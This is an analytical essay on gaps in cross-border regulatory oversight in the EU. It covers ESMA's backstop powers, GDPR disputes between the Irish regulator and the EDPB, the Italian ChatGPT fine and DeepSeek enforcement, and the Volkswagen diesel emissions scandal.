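# National regulators and supranational backstops: gaps in the oversight of cross-border technology

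## How oversight is divided between national regulators and a higher body

Companies sell software, cars, aircraft and financial services across borders, but most of the officials who check them work for a single country. In several fields, governments have put a second body above the national regulators to step in when one of them does too little. The European Union has gone furthest with this arrangement.

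Suppose a firm has its head office in country A and users in all 27 EU countries, 2% of them in A. The firm does something that costs its users €100 million in total, and a proper investigation, with the litigation that follows, would cost A's regulator €5 million. Acting is worthwhile for the EU as a whole, but A would spend €5 million to prevent €2 million of harm at home, and might also lose jobs and tax revenue if the firm left. More generally, a regulator that looks only at its own country will act when the cost of acting, c, is below sH, where H is the total harm and s is the share of it that falls at home. Action is worthwhile for all the countries together whenever c is below H. When c is between sH and H, the regulator has a reason to leave the firm alone, and this range widens as the home share shrinks.

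Real regulators are not this calculating, but banking offers some evidence that the incentive matters. In *Supervising cross-border banks*, Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2013) used bank-level data from the financial crisis and found that national regulators let banks become more fragile before intervening when more of the deposits and assets were foreign, and also when fewer of the shareholders were foreign. The shareholder result fits the incentive because home shareholders gain if a weak bank stays open. This evidence covers only one industry in one crisis, but it matches what the arithmetic predicts.

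The home authority is the regulator of the country where a firm is established or obtained its approval. A host authority is the regulator of a country where people use a product approved elsewhere. Under mutual recognition, an approval given in one country is valid in the others; in finance, the resulting right is called a passport. A host authority therefore usually cannot require a second approval, even if it considers the first inadequate. A backstop is a body above the national regulators that can advise, review, overrule or replace them when national oversight fails. The same questions of oversight now arise for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they too are based in one country and have users in most others.

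### What a backstop can do

Backstops vary widely in strength. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU agency for financial markets, is a useful example because it has nearly the full range of backstop powers. Most of them come from a single regulation, and its current text is available on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's law database.

Guidance is ESMA's weakest power. It can issue guidelines and recommendations on its own initiative, and national regulators must "make every effort to comply", but a reluctant regulator faces no deadline for changing its practice. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, argues that such guidance is still hard to ignore, because a regulator that departs from it has to explain why and may be publicly named. This pressure probably works best on regulators that care what their colleagues think.

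The next measure is peer review, in which a committee drawn from ESMA's staff and the national regulators examines how one or more of those regulators work, including their resources, their independence and the penalties they impose. ESMA chooses the subjects in a public two-year plan and can add urgent ones. Its Board of Supervisors, where the heads of the national regulators hold the votes, adopts the report, and the committee follows up after two years. The remedies are recommendations and opinions, which a regulator can ignore just as it can ignore guidance, but the review puts its failings on record.

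Binding dispute settlement is a stronger power, but ESMA can use it only in the kinds of case that the financial laws specify. The process usually starts when one national regulator objects to another's action or inaction, though some laws also allow ESMA to start it on its own initiative. If no other time limit applies and a regulator has not taken an action within two months of another's request, both must tell ESMA that they have not agreed. ESMA then sets a time limit for conciliation and acts as mediator. If conciliation fails, it can order a regulator to act or to revoke a decision. The process is weak because it usually depends on a regulator being willing to bring a dispute against another that it works with regularly.

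ESMA can also take over a case when a national regulator appears to be breaking EU law by failing to apply it. Another regulator, the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member governments), the Commission or ESMA's own stakeholder group can ask ESMA to investigate. ESMA can also investigate on its own initiative, including on well-supported information from a member of the public. It has two months from opening an investigation to send the regulator a recommendation, and the regulator has ten working days to say what it will do. If the regulator has not complied within a month, the Commission may issue a formal opinion, no later than three months after the recommendation, or four with an extension. ESMA can order the firm itself to stop a practice only if the regulator disregards that opinion as well. ESMA's decision then overrides any earlier decision by the regulator.

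On paper, the process takes at most six months from the start of an investigation to the formal opinion, but nobody is obliged to begin it. ESMA must tell whoever made the request how it intends to proceed, but it investigates only "where appropriate". It "may" then recommend, and the Commission "may" give an opinion. A decision against the firm also requires that the rule in question bind firms directly and that timely action be necessary to protect fair competition or the orderly working of the market. A separate route exists for emergencies, but the Council must first declare one, and the declaration lapses after a month unless the Council renews it.

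Direct supervision needs no trigger or handover, because the legislature names a class of firms and the higher body regulates them from the first day. ESMA already supervises credit rating agencies this way, and stakeholder advice published by ESMA (2026) lists more recent additions, among them firms that rate companies on environmental and social criteria. These are still exceptions. A presidency note of the Council of the EU describes supervision as resting mostly with national authorities, with ESMA mainly coordinating. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to move significant trading venues, clearing houses and securities depositories to ESMA as well. Bird & Bird's *European Commission introduces Market Integration and Supervision Package* notes that, under the same proposal, ESMA could suspend a firm's passport, its right to sell across borders, after a serious breach.

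Other EU laws mix these powers differently. Under data protection law, one home authority, called the lead authority, handles a cross-border case for all the others. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of its rules on AI systems.

### The infringement procedure

In every sector, the Commission can fall back on the infringement procedure, which is legal action against a member state that breaks EU law. According to the European Commission's *Stages of an infringement procedure*, it begins with a letter of formal notice, to which the government usually has two months to reply. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it can send a reasoned opinion, which is a formal request to comply. After that it can take the state to the Court of Justice. A first judgment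 normally only establishes the breach. To get a fine, the Commission has to go back to the Court and show that the state has not carried out the judgment. The exception is when a government never notified the Commission of the national law implementing a directive, in which case the Commission can ask for a fine the first time it goes to the Court.

The European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024) reports how long infringement cases take. The Commission opened 9,051 cases between 2012 and 2023 and had closed 7,653 of them by the end of that period. About three-quarters ended at the letter of formal notice, after 1.2 years on average. Cases that ended only after a first judgment took 4.7 years. Years can also pass before the first letter. The Commission received one complaint about France's treatment of EU citizens' families in 2012 and began the formal procedure in 2019, and France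 changed its rules in 2021.

Fines lead to compliance in most cases, but not all. By the end of 2023, the Court had imposed fines in 47 cases. In 31 of them the government complied, on average 1.3 years later. The other 16 were still open and had cost €1.4 billion so far, and in six of these the state had been paying for more than eight years. The Commission says this is because some breaches take years of construction or investment to fix. That is a reasonable explanation for an environmental case, but less so when a regulator has not opened a case.

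The procedure does discipline governments, mostly by threat, but it is much less suited to correcting weak supervision of a single firm. Of the 9,051 cases, 5,902 concerned governments that had missed a deadline for writing a directive into national law, and a missing statute is far easier to prove than a half-hearted investigation. The auditors also note that the Commission has almost complete discretion over whether to start a case, and that it does not usually pursue a complaint about an individual wrong decision unless there are signs of a general practice. The defendant is the state, which pays any fine, and the firm is not a party, so it can go on selling until a regulator with power over it decides otherwise.

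### The limit on handing power to agencies

The EU's treaties, as the Court of Justice reads them, do not allow an agency such as ESMA to step in whenever it sees fit. In 1958, in a case brought by the steel company Meroni, the Court ruled that an EU institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers", because judges can check their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate "a wide margin of discretion", since that would, in the passage reproduced by Patrin (2021), bring about "an actual transfer of responsibility". The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when the United Kingdom challenged ESMA's emergency power to restrict short selling, the sale of shares that the seller does not own in the hope that the price will fall. The Advocate General, who advises the judges, agreed with the United Kingdom on one point. According to the Court's summary, he found that the power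 replaced national decisions with EU ones, which went beyond the treaty article that the legislature had relied on. The judges nevertheless upheld the power. According to the Court's *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to adopt emergency measures* (2014), ESMA could use it only against a threat with cross-border implications, only where national regulators had done nothing or too little, and only with a review at least every three months.

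How much discretion an agency may have is not entirely settled. When the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, resolved the Spanish lender Banco Popular in 2017 by transferring all its shares to Banco Santander for one euro, the Commission approved the scheme in less than an hour. On appeal, the Court held that the technical and discretionary aspects of such a scheme are inseparable, so that, as Simoncini reads the ruling, nobody can challenge the Board's decision separately from the Commission's approval. In December 2025, in a case brought by the failed Latvian bank ABLV, the Court confirmed that the Board needs no one's endorsement when it decides not to resolve a bank. The old limit still has force, though. Roux (2026) reported in *Some of ESMA’s empowerments need further framing, legal service says* that the Council's lawyers wanted tighter conditions on the powers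 ESMA would gain under the December 2025 proposal.

This explains much of the design of EU backstops. Their designers can attach conditions to the agency's power, or leave the discretionary decision to the Commission, which is itself a treaty institution. ESMA's procedure for taking over a case does both, which is a large part of why it has so many steps.

### Four kinds of gap

Oversight can fail in different ways, and a remedy for one may be useless for another. A short test separates them.

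- No authority exists: nobody can name an office with the legal power to act.
- The authority does not act: an office has the power and the evidence, and no decision follows.
- Authorities disagree: two offices have looked at the same conduct and reached conclusions that cannot both stand.
- Two authorities each think the other is responsible: ask either one who should handle the case, and it names the other.

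Binding settlement is designed to resolve disagreements between national regulators, and it can also resolve disputes over which one is responsible. It does little when a regulator fails to act and no other regulator wants to challenge it. Where no authority exists, a higher body with powers only over national regulators has no one to correct, so the legislature has to act. These cases are also hard to tell apart in practice, because a regulator that doesn't want to act can always claim to doubt its jurisdiction.

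National regulators stay silent for several reasons besides the uneven burdens in the opening example. Officials who deal with the same firm for years, and may hope to work for it, come to share its views, a problem known as capture. Regulators may also lack capacity. A small country can be home to a very large company, and its regulator may have a few dozen staff facing a legal department several times that size. Mutual recognition also makes countries compete for business. A firm that can sell everywhere on one approval will look for the country that grants it quickly and requires little afterwards, and that country gains the fees and the jobs.

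Missing information contributes to gaps in oversight and to disputes over responsibility. Complaints accumulate in the host countries while the home authority holds the firm's files, so no one has all the information. ESMA (2026), in its chair's opening statement to a parliamentary hearing, argued that EU-level supervision would pool scarce expertise and that EU-wide data would reveal threats earlier. ESMA was arguing for more powers for itself, but its point about data is still a good one.

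Oversight is not fully centralised, mainly because the higher body often depends on the national one for information. In *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2017) modelled a central agency that has authority over banks but relies on local supervisors to collect information. In their model, standards become tougher, but the amount of information collected can rise or fall, depending on how far apart the two supervisors' aims are and how the banks react. It might fall because a local inspector who expects the central agency to be harsher than she thinks right has less reason to look hard. In *Supranational Supervision*, Beck and Wagner (2014) make the degree of centralisation depend on how much harm a failure does across borders and how much the costs of failure differ between countries. The more those costs differ, the worse a single policy fits.

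There are also practical reasons to leave oversight to national regulators. Inspectors have to read internal emails and interview staff in the local language. An order to a firm may need a national court to enforce it. If a national regulator closes a business or lets a dangerous one keep operating, voters can hold someone to account through their own parliament, which is harder with an agency in another country.

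## Data protection: a lead national authority and a board that can overrule it

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national regulator runs each investigation, and a board of national regulators makes the final decision when they disagree. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Unlike ESMA, the board can settle a dispute in any cross-border case, and it has done so in several of the largest.

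### How a cross-border case proceeds

A company's lead authority is the regulator of the EU country where it has its main establishment. This is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data. A registered office alone does not qualify. The lead authority is the company's single point of contact, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. *L'Europa val bene una birra* (Zallone, 2026) notes that a company that takes these decisions outside the EU has no main establishment there and falls outside the one-stop shop, and that the company has to prove where it takes them. Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the biggest cases.

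The lead authority investigates, writes a draft decision and sends it to the host authorities. Under the procedure in the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Article 65 FAQ*, they have four weeks to object. An objection must concern whether the company broke the GDPR or whether the proposed sanction complies with it, and it must show what risk the draft poses to people's rights. If nobody objects, the lead authority adopts its decision. If it accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the host authorities have two weeks to respond. If it rejects one, Article 65 requires it to refer the case to the board, where each national authority has a seat.

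The board then has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and can extend this by a month in a complex case. If it can't reach a two-thirds majority in that time, it decides within two more weeks by simple majority, and its chair breaks a tie. The decision binds the national authorities. The lead authority has a month to turn it into a final decision against the company. The board can also settle which authority should lead.

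This process starts with a draft decision, so if the lead authority never writes one, the others have nothing to object to. Article 66 lets them act without a draft. If a host authority sees an urgent need to protect people, it can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months and then ask the board to make them final. Any authority can also ask for an urgent decision when it thinks the responsible authority has failed to act. The board has two weeks to answer, by simple majority.

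Two attempts to use Article 66 had very different results. In 2021 Hamburg's regulator barred Facebook for three months from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, but the board declined to order final measures because it did not find the urgency proved. In 2023 Norway's regulator banned Meta from targeting advertisements by people's behaviour without their consent, and that October the board told the Irish regulator to impose the ban across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Urgency was much easier to show in the Norwegian case because the Irish regulator had already found Meta's practice unlawful. Hamburg had no such finding to rely on, and a host authority usually has none when the lead authority has not acted.

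### WhatsApp and Meta

On 10 December 2018 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp told its users enough about what it did with their data. The inquiry also covered non-users whose phone numbers WhatsApp obtained from its users' contact lists. According to the EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021), an investigator finished her report in September 2019. A separate decision-maker at the same authority took another 15 months, with several rounds of submissions from the company, to produce a draft decision. The draft went to the other authorities on 24 December 2020 and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million.

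Eight authorities objected: the German federal regulator and the regulators of Baden-Württemberg, France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal. The Irish regulator offered compromises in April 2021, but none satisfied all eight, and it referred the case to the board on 3 June. The board decided on 28 July. The Irish regulator issued its final decision on 20 August, 32 months after the inquiry began, and the board's review took only eight weeks of that time.

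Much of the dispute over fines concerned one phrase in the GDPR. When a company breaks several provisions through linked uses of data, the total fine may not exceed "the amount specified for the gravest infringement". The Irish regulator took this to mean that only the fine for the worst breach counts. If a regulator set fines of €40 million, €20 million and €10 million for three linked breaches, the company would pay €40 million. The board took the phrase to mean the legal maximum for the worst breach, so the company could pay the full €70 million if that maximum was at least €70 million. It objected that, on the Irish reading, a company would pay the same for one breach as for many.

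Germany's federal regulator also thought the proposed fine was too small. It called the fine "hardly noticeable" for the Facebook group and calculated that it came to at most €0.11 per affected person, counting 326 million users and 125 million non-users. The Irish regulator replied that turnover sets the maximum fine but is not a main factor in deciding the actual amount.

The board told the Irish regulator to count every infringement, use the turnover of the whole Facebook group and raise the fine, but it did not name a sum. The regulator imposed four fines totalling €225 million, or about €0.50 per person. The largest, €90 million, was for breaching the GDPR's general principle of transparency, which the regulator had not found in its draft. The total was still small compared with the legal maximum, which depends on turnover. Facebook's revenue in 2020 was about $86 billion.

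The board rejected some of the objections. Hungary and Italy wanted it to treat WhatsApp's conduct as intentional, but it agreed with the Irish regulator that the conduct was negligent. It also found that Hungary had not shown that WhatsApp was secretly profiling people, and it rejected Poland's complaint about the fine as insufficiently reasoned. The board overruled the Irish regulator on how to calculate a fine and on some of the breaches, but left much of the regulator's analysis of the company's conduct in place.

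The gap between the draft and the final decision was wider in the case that produced the largest GDPR fine so far. After investigating Facebook's transfers of European users' data to the United States, the Irish regulator proposed in 2022 to order Meta to suspend the transfers, but not to fine it. Four other authorities wanted a fine. In April 2023 the board sided with them and told the Irish regulator to start its calculation at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum. The regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in May. The suspension order mattered less, because in July, before it took effect, the European Commission approved a new legal basis for sending data to the United States.

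### How often the board overrules Ireland

The best-known figure about Irish enforcement comes from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, which calculated in May 2023 that the board had overruled 75% of the Irish regulator's decisions in cross-border investigations, each time to demand tougher action. According to the Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog’s data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023), ICCL used the board's register of final decisions and added three from January 2023 that were not yet in it. Without those three, the figure was 88%. The board had overruled only one other country's regulator in this way, and only once.

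These percentages rest on very few cases. The ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023), as updated at the end of May, lowered the figure to 67% and counted eight finalised Irish decisions in big investigations. Two-thirds of eight is not a whole number, so the percentage must come from a slightly different set. With so few cases, a single decision moves the result by around ten points. The comparison with other countries is also weaker than it looks, since few of them lead cases of this size. And a decision counts as overruled even when the lead authority won several disputed points, as it did with WhatsApp.

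Still, the board asked for a harsher penalty in every case ICCL counted. If the Irish regulator and the others had differed only because the law was new and unclear, the board should have asked for a lighter penalty in some of the disputes.

The Irish regulator has defended its record by citing complexity, resources and procedure. Its largest cases raise legal questions that no court has answered, and a company with a large legal budget will contest any shortcut. In the WhatsApp case, the regulator pointed out that the authorities had no agreed method for fining linked breaches and had applied the rule differently. It also declined to give more weight to an earlier Dutch investigation, because that might make the decision harder to defend in the Irish courts. This caution is reasonable for the authority that has to defend the decision, but it means the company's willingness to litigate affects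 the penalty before any court has heard the case.

The argument that the regulator lacked resources was stronger in the early years. In 2019 the regulator said publicly that the government had granted less than a third of the extra money it requested. By 2023, according to ICCL's *5 years* (2023), the regulator's budget was among the five largest in the EU, and ICCL did not consider funding the main cause of the problem. ICCL pointed instead to how the regulator handled complaints. It had closed 83% of the cross-border complaints it received by "amicable resolution", a settlement with the complainant that involves no enforcement measure.

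Open conflict has since become less common. The Irish regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 and TikTok €530 million in May 2025, and both times it reported that no other authority had objected to its draft decision. It may have learned what the others will accept, or they may have become less inclined to object. The size of the fines suggests that the first explanation is at least partly right. The regulator also has an open inquiry into Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

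PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) puts Ireland's total GDPR fines at roughly €2.8 billion by mid-2024. It also attributes to Ireland €531 million of the €1.15 billion in fines across the European Economic Area in 2025, nearly all of it from TikTok. But the privacy group noyb said in September 2025 that companies had paid only 0.6% of the fines the Irish regulator had imposed on large firms. Most of the rest was under appeal and may still be paid, but a fine that takes many years to collect is a weaker deterrent. At the time, noyb was objecting to the appointment of Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, as one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners. Her career raises concern about regulatory capture but is not evidence of how she will decide cases.

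Portugal also has a problem with enforcement. Its regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. It blames a paper-based penalty procedure and a shortage of legal staff, and has asked parliament to change the procedure. Although the board can correct a draft decision that is too lenient, it cannot provide the staff an authority needs to prepare decisions.

### Disputes over the board's powers

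The Irish regulator has gone to court over how far the board can direct it. McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System* traces the dispute to 2018 complaints from people in Belgium, Germany and Austria about the use of their data for targeted advertising on Meta's services. Other authorities objected that the Irish regulator's drafts had not examined important matters. In December 2022 the board agreed and told the regulator to investigate those matters and write new drafts. The regulator asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul that instruction.

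The regulator argued that an objection to a draft can concern only what the draft contains. The GDPR gives a lead authority one month after the board's ruling to adopt its final decision, which leaves no time for a new investigation. The regulator inferred from this that the board could require only amendments. It also argued that each national regulator decides the scope of its own investigations, subject to its country's courts.

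In *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), the General Court of the European Union rejected these arguments. It reasoned that if a draft decision leaves out part of a case, nobody can know whether the company broke the law in that part, so other authorities must be able to object to the omission. The one-month limit applies when a final decision can follow at once. Otherwise the lead authority can decide the part that is ready and continue investigating the rest. The court held that the board can widen the scope of an investigation, but that the lead authority still decides how to conduct it.

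After the ruling, a lead authority can no longer avoid being overruled simply by leaving the difficult question out of its draft. The ruling does not help when the authority produces no draft at all. It also came nearly seven years after the complaints, and the new investigation that the board wanted had not yet begun.

WhatsApp's case also tested who can challenge the board. The company asked the General Court to annul the board's 2021 decision, but in December 2022 the court refused to hear the case. It regarded the decision as an intermediate step addressed to regulators, so WhatsApp could challenge only the Irish decision that followed, in an Irish court. On 10 February 2026 the higher court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, disagreed. According to its press release, *GDPR* (2026), the board's decision affected WhatsApp directly because it was final on the points in dispute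 and left the Irish regulator no discretion over them. More than seven years after the inquiry began, the case went back to the General Court for a ruling on whether WhatsApp broke the rules.

The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) quotes the company calling the board an "unelected authority" that should answer to the EU courts. Most regulators are unelected, but the demand for review is fair. If the national regulator has to carry out an order it cannot change, a national appeal challenges the wrong body. The drawback is that a company can now contest one fine in two sets of courts.

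### Time limits from 2027

The GDPR sets deadlines for the board but none for the lead authority's investigation, which took up most of the time in the WhatsApp case. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 will add deadlines for investigations. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, applies from 2 April 2027. Its rules on investigations will cover only those that regulators open, or that arise from complaints made, after that date.

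Under the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), the authority that receives a complaint has six weeks to pass it to the presumed lead authority. The presumed lead authority then has six weeks to confirm that it is responsible or refer a dispute over responsibility to the board. If it does neither, the first authority must make the referral. Within three months of confirming, the lead authority must send a summary of the facts, the legal issues and the proposed scope of the investigation to the other authorities, which have four weeks to comment.

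If the lead and host authorities cannot agree on the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the board for an urgent binding decision. The Irish regulator and the board argued over scope at the end of the Meta cases, and this rule moves such disputes earlier. In return, host authorities largely lose the right to reopen scope once they see the draft decision, unless the lead authority has ignored what was agreed or new facts have emerged.

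The main deadline is 15 months from the lead authority's confirmation to its draft decision. In a complex case it can extend this once, by up to 12 months. Simple cases have a limit of 12 months and need fewer steps, and a complaint can end early if the breach has stopped and the complainant does not object. Had the new limits applied from the day the WhatsApp inquiry opened, the comparison would look like this:

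| Stage | WhatsApp case | Limit under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Start to draft decision | 24½ months | 15 months, or 27 with an extension |
| End of objection period to referral | about 4½ months | 3 months |
| Referral to the board's decision | 8 weeks | about 4 months at most |
| The board's decision to final decision | 3 weeks | 1 month from notification |

With a full extension, the Irish regulator would have met the deadline for its draft. The regulation should therefore do more to speed up cases that drag on for many years than large investigations that move at what has been a normal pace. A disputed complaint that used all the available time could still take more than three years to reach a final decision, before any appeals.

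Missing the deadline has limited consequences. A late step remains valid, which is sensible because a company could otherwise escape a fine by waiting for its regulator to run out of time. A complainant who sues a regulator for inaction can cite the missed deadline. A host authority also gains a version of the urgent procedure that Hamburg could not use. If the lead authority extends its deadline and then misses the new one, a host authority that warned of a need to act can impose temporary measures at home without proving urgency. As the article is worded, this does not apply if the lead authority lets the original 15 months run out without an extension.

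The regulation also lets the lead authority decide when many cases start. Its time limits run from a step in the handling of complaints, and there is no deadline for opening an inquiry on a regulator's own initiative, which is how the WhatsApp case began. The board will at least have to publish the average length of cases each year, which will make slow authorities easier to identify.

### ChatGPT: a case that moved to Ireland

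A company without a main establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and each national regulator can act for people in its own country. OpenAI was in this position when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew the service from Italy. On 11 April the Garante suspended its order on several conditions, including a public information campaign, and ChatGPT was available there again by the end of the month.

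The order showed how quickly a host authority can act when it does not have to wait for others. It also left OpenAI exposed to up to 30 separate investigations. On 13 April the board set up a task force to help the national authorities share information and coordinate. In May 2024 the task force published preliminary common views on how the GDPR applied to ChatGPT. It did not decide whether OpenAI had complied, and it had no power to do so or to give the case to one authority. The board could not use its power to settle a disputed draft either, because without a lead authority there was no shared draft to dispute.

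OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault and six days before the Italian order. On 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised that subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU and became its lead authority. Other national regulators with open investigations sent their files to Dublin. The Garante had notified OpenAI of formal charges three weeks earlier and continued its own case. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign in the Italian media. The charges included failing to report the data breach, training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, and having no system to check users' ages.

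A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. PPC Land reports that the judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the board about companies that move or create their main establishment during a case. Under that opinion, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already adopted its final decision. The Garante argued that this should apply only to continuing breaches, not to ones that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. The judge replied that a court would then have to examine the alleged breaches before it could know which regulator had the right to investigate them.

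A fixed cut-off makes sense, since two regulators might otherwise spend years arguing over who is responsible. But if the cut-off is the final decision, a company can change its regulator until the last day of an investigation. The judge did not find that OpenAI set up its subsidiary for this purpose, and a company with many European users has ordinary reasons to open an office in Dublin. Still, the rule gives companies under investigation an incentive to switch regulators. A cut-off at the formal notice of charges would be just as easy to apply and would have left this case with the Italian regulator.

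The court never ruled on the alleged breaches, so its judgment did not clear OpenAI. A commentary published by the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) questioned the size of the fine but considered the findings of non-compliance difficult to contest. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) concludes that the authority's procedural loss had the practical effect of a loss on the merits. Any further action on the alleged breaches now falls to the Irish regulator, which would have to examine events from 2022 and 2023 that the Italian authority has already spent years investigating.

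### DeepSeek: a developer with no establishment to regulate

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became widely known in Europe for its chatbot, which stored users' data in China. DeepSeek had no EU establishment either. When the Garante asked what data it collected, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Regulators in Ireland, France and several other countries also sent questions or issued warnings. In February the board widened the ChatGPT task force to cover data protection enforcement against AI companies generally.

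Berlin's regulator asked DeepSeek in May to withdraw its app from Germany or make its transfers of data to China lawful, and the company did neither. In June the regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, using a procedure in the EU's law on online platforms. The law required Apple and Google to examine the report but let them decide whether to remove the app. Each of these authorities had the power to act against DeepSeek, but the company had no office or bank account within their reach, and a decision by the board would have met the same obstacle.

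## Diesel emissions: one country's approval accepted by all the others

When the Volkswagen scandal broke in September 2015, every EU country had to accept a car model that any one national authority had approved, and no European body could correct the approval. Regulators in the other countries had no right to object before the approval became final, unlike host authorities in data protection, which can object to a lead authority's draft.

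### How a car gets its approval

Before it can sell a new car model in the EU, a manufacturer needs a type approval, a certificate that the model meets more than 70 safety, environmental and technical requirements. The manufacturer applies to a national type-approval authority of its choice. A testing organisation designated by the authority, called a technical service, then tests a sample car, often in the manufacturer's own laboratory. Once the model is approved, the manufacturer declares that every car it builds matches the approved type, and it can sell the model in all member states. For aircraft, by contrast, a single EU agency certifies the design.

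After the scandal, the European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, which heard 64 witnesses. According to the *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017), many manufacturers used a particular authority for geographical or historical reasons, but speed, fees and a flexible reading of the rules also influenced the choice. The manufacturer usually picked the technical service as well, and authorities seldom challenged its choice. Formal refusals were very rare, because a manufacturer that expected one would stop the process. Countries disagreed on whether it could then try another authority.

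Fees from manufacturers partly financed both the authorities and the technical services, and some technical services also sold manufacturers advice on emission tests. The authorities and technical services denied that this affected their independence, and the Commission told the inquiry it had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest. But technical services had a financial incentive not to run extra tests on their own initiative, because they would have had to pay for them and might have lost a customer. No national authority ever asked for extra tests to look for cheating.

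### Defeat devices and the laboratory test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Manufacturers can eliminate most of them by recirculating exhaust gas through the engine or treating it in a catalyst. But some of these systems use extra fuel, some need regular refills of a urea solution, and some can clog engine parts. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to run them as little as the rules allow.

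A defeat device is any part of a car's design, usually software, that senses conditions such as temperature, speed or time and weakens the emission controls in normal driving. The EU has banned defeat devices in cars since the late 1990s, with a few exceptions. The most important exception allows a device that is needed to protect the engine from damage or to keep the car running safely. Every manufacturer that answered the inquiry's questionnaire said it relied on the exceptions.

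The official test made cheating easy. It always lasted about 20 minutes, began with a cold engine, took place at 20 to 30 °C and followed the same gentle pattern of speeds, averaging 34 km/h. Volkswagen's software recognised this pattern and turned the emission controls fully on. Other manufacturers used cruder methods. Some cars reduced their controls in air below 17 °C, and others about 20 minutes after the engine started. Repeating the official test could not expose these methods, since the cars were set up to pass it.

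The software was too complex to read in practice, so changing the test conditions was more promising. An engine that starts warm should normally emit less NOx over the test than one that starts cold, so a car that emits more after a warm start is suspicious. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the inquiry that such a result was one of its reasons for questioning Volkswagen further.

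Diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) puts average emissions at around 800 milligrams per kilometre for diesel cars approved under the Euro 5 standard, which had a limit of 180. Under the next standard, Euro 6, the average was around 450 and the limit was 80. The limit had fallen by 56% but real emissions by only 44%, so the newer cars exceeded their limit by a larger factor. The problem extended beyond Volkswagen. When the French government tested 52 vehicles after the scandal, only four met their limit outside the laboratory, according to early results that Gieseke and Gerbrandy cite.

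A large gap between a car's laboratory and road emissions did not prove that the car had a defeat device. The test was so undemanding that a manufacturer could tune a car to pass it without software that recognised the test. Before 2015, most regulators accepted this innocent explanation for the gap.

### What the authorities knew before 2015

The Commission and national authorities had known about the gap between laboratory and road emissions since at least 2004 or 2005, when the Commission was preparing the Euro 5 and Euro 6 rules. From 2010 the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, measured the gap using portable equipment on the road. In April 2012 the centre emailed other Commission departments about a diesel car that met its limit only between 20 and 30 °C, the range used in the official test. An official in the industry department replied that this was "a clear case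 of 'hard' cycle beating", meaning that the manufacturer had designed the car specifically to pass the test. The head of that department later told the inquiry that nobody had informed him of the email, and no action followed. In 2013 the centre published a report that raised the possibility of defeat strategies.

The Commission responded mainly by developing a road test for future models. It considered enforcement against existing models to be the job of the member states. The member states and manufacturers told the inquiry that they had understood the law to require only that a car pass the laboratory test. Some national bodies that governments had named to check cars already on sale didn't know they had the job.

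American researchers produced the evidence that led to Volkswagen's exposure. In 2013 a team at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment, and published the results in May 2014. Two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it, so road driving alone could not explain the result. The EPA and California's regulator spent more than a year pressing Volkswagen for an explanation and warned that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without one. The company then admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. On 18 September 2015 the EPA issued a formal notice alleging that the cars emitted up to 40 times the US standard in normal use. Volkswagen said that 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

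The American regulators could require Volkswagen to justify how its emission controls worked, so they did not need to find the software themselves. Nor could the company seek approval from another authority to sell in the United States. In the EU, car manufacturers did not have to disclose their emission strategies until 2016, although makers of heavy trucks already had to. A European authority that refused to approve a car also risked losing the manufacturer's business to another country.

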